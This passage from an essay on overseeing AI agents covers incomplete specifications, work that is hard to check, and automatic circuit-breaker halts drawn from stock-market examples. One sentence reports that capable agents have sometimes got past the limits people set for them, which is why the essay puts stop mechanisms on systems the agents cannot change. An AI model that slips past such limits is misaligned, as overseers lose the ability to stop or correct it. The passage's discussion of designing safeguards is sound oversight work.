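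However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a company wants a program to sort its customers' names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The company also has to specify that the output contains exactly the same names as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete specification for treating customers fairly. A person still has to read the specification and notice what is missing, which is the same problem as with incomplete contracts.

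For some tasks, checking is harder than doing. Anyone can claim that a large program has no security flaws, but confirming this without a formal proof means searching all of it. A company may need ten years to find out whether its strategy was good. Scientific papers fall somewhere between these two cases. Kostakos points out that one author with AI can produce more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a reviewing committee can read in a full review cycle, and a reviewer who wants to be sure of a result may have to repeat the experiment.

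Owners can make some work easier to oversee by asking agents for evidence that anyone can check, such as a test that a faulty program fails. Laypeople can oversee very capable agents on such work because they can see whether the result is right. The comparison with the patient and the surgeon gives little reassurance about work whose results stay hidden or take years to appear.

### Halts that need no human judgement

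Some checks work at machine speed and don't require anyone to judge the agent's work. US stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. This rule, known as a circuit breaker, applies whatever the reason for the fall.

Even a short halt can help. On 6 May 2010, when computers were doing much of the trading, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An automatic safeguard stopped trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

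Companies could apply similar limits to AI agents. A bank might freeze an agent's account if it paid out more than £10,000 in an hour, and a company might suspend an agent that deleted more than a hundred files. In the earlier example, if a person took ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the 1,000 agents would make more than 3,300 decisions in that time. An automatic halt could stop them all within seconds.

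Such a halt depends on a measurement. Exchanges can measure prices, but an agent that gives slightly bad advice to every customer may never cross a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also stops more legitimate work.

Badly chosen limits can make things worse. China introduced circuit breakers for its stock markets in January 2016 and suspended them the same week. They had closed the markets early on two of the four days they were in force, and many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could trap them.

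Stopping also has to be safe. An exchange can close for 15 minutes without much harm, but a hospital or a power grid can't switch off the agents that run it without a fallback, such as staff who can take over or a simpler program that keeps essential equipment running. Because capable agents have sometimes got past the limits people set for them, the mechanism that stops them should run on a system they can't change.

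After the agents are halted, someone has to decide whether to restart them. If most halts are false alarms, people may start restarting the agents without looking into the cause, much as busy reviewers approve code without comment. A stock exchange can reopen on a schedule because thousands of investors, with their own money at risk, have had time to reconsider the prices. But a company that halts its agents has to find people who can work out what went wrong, and if the agents have been doing the work for years, few of its staff may still know how to do it.
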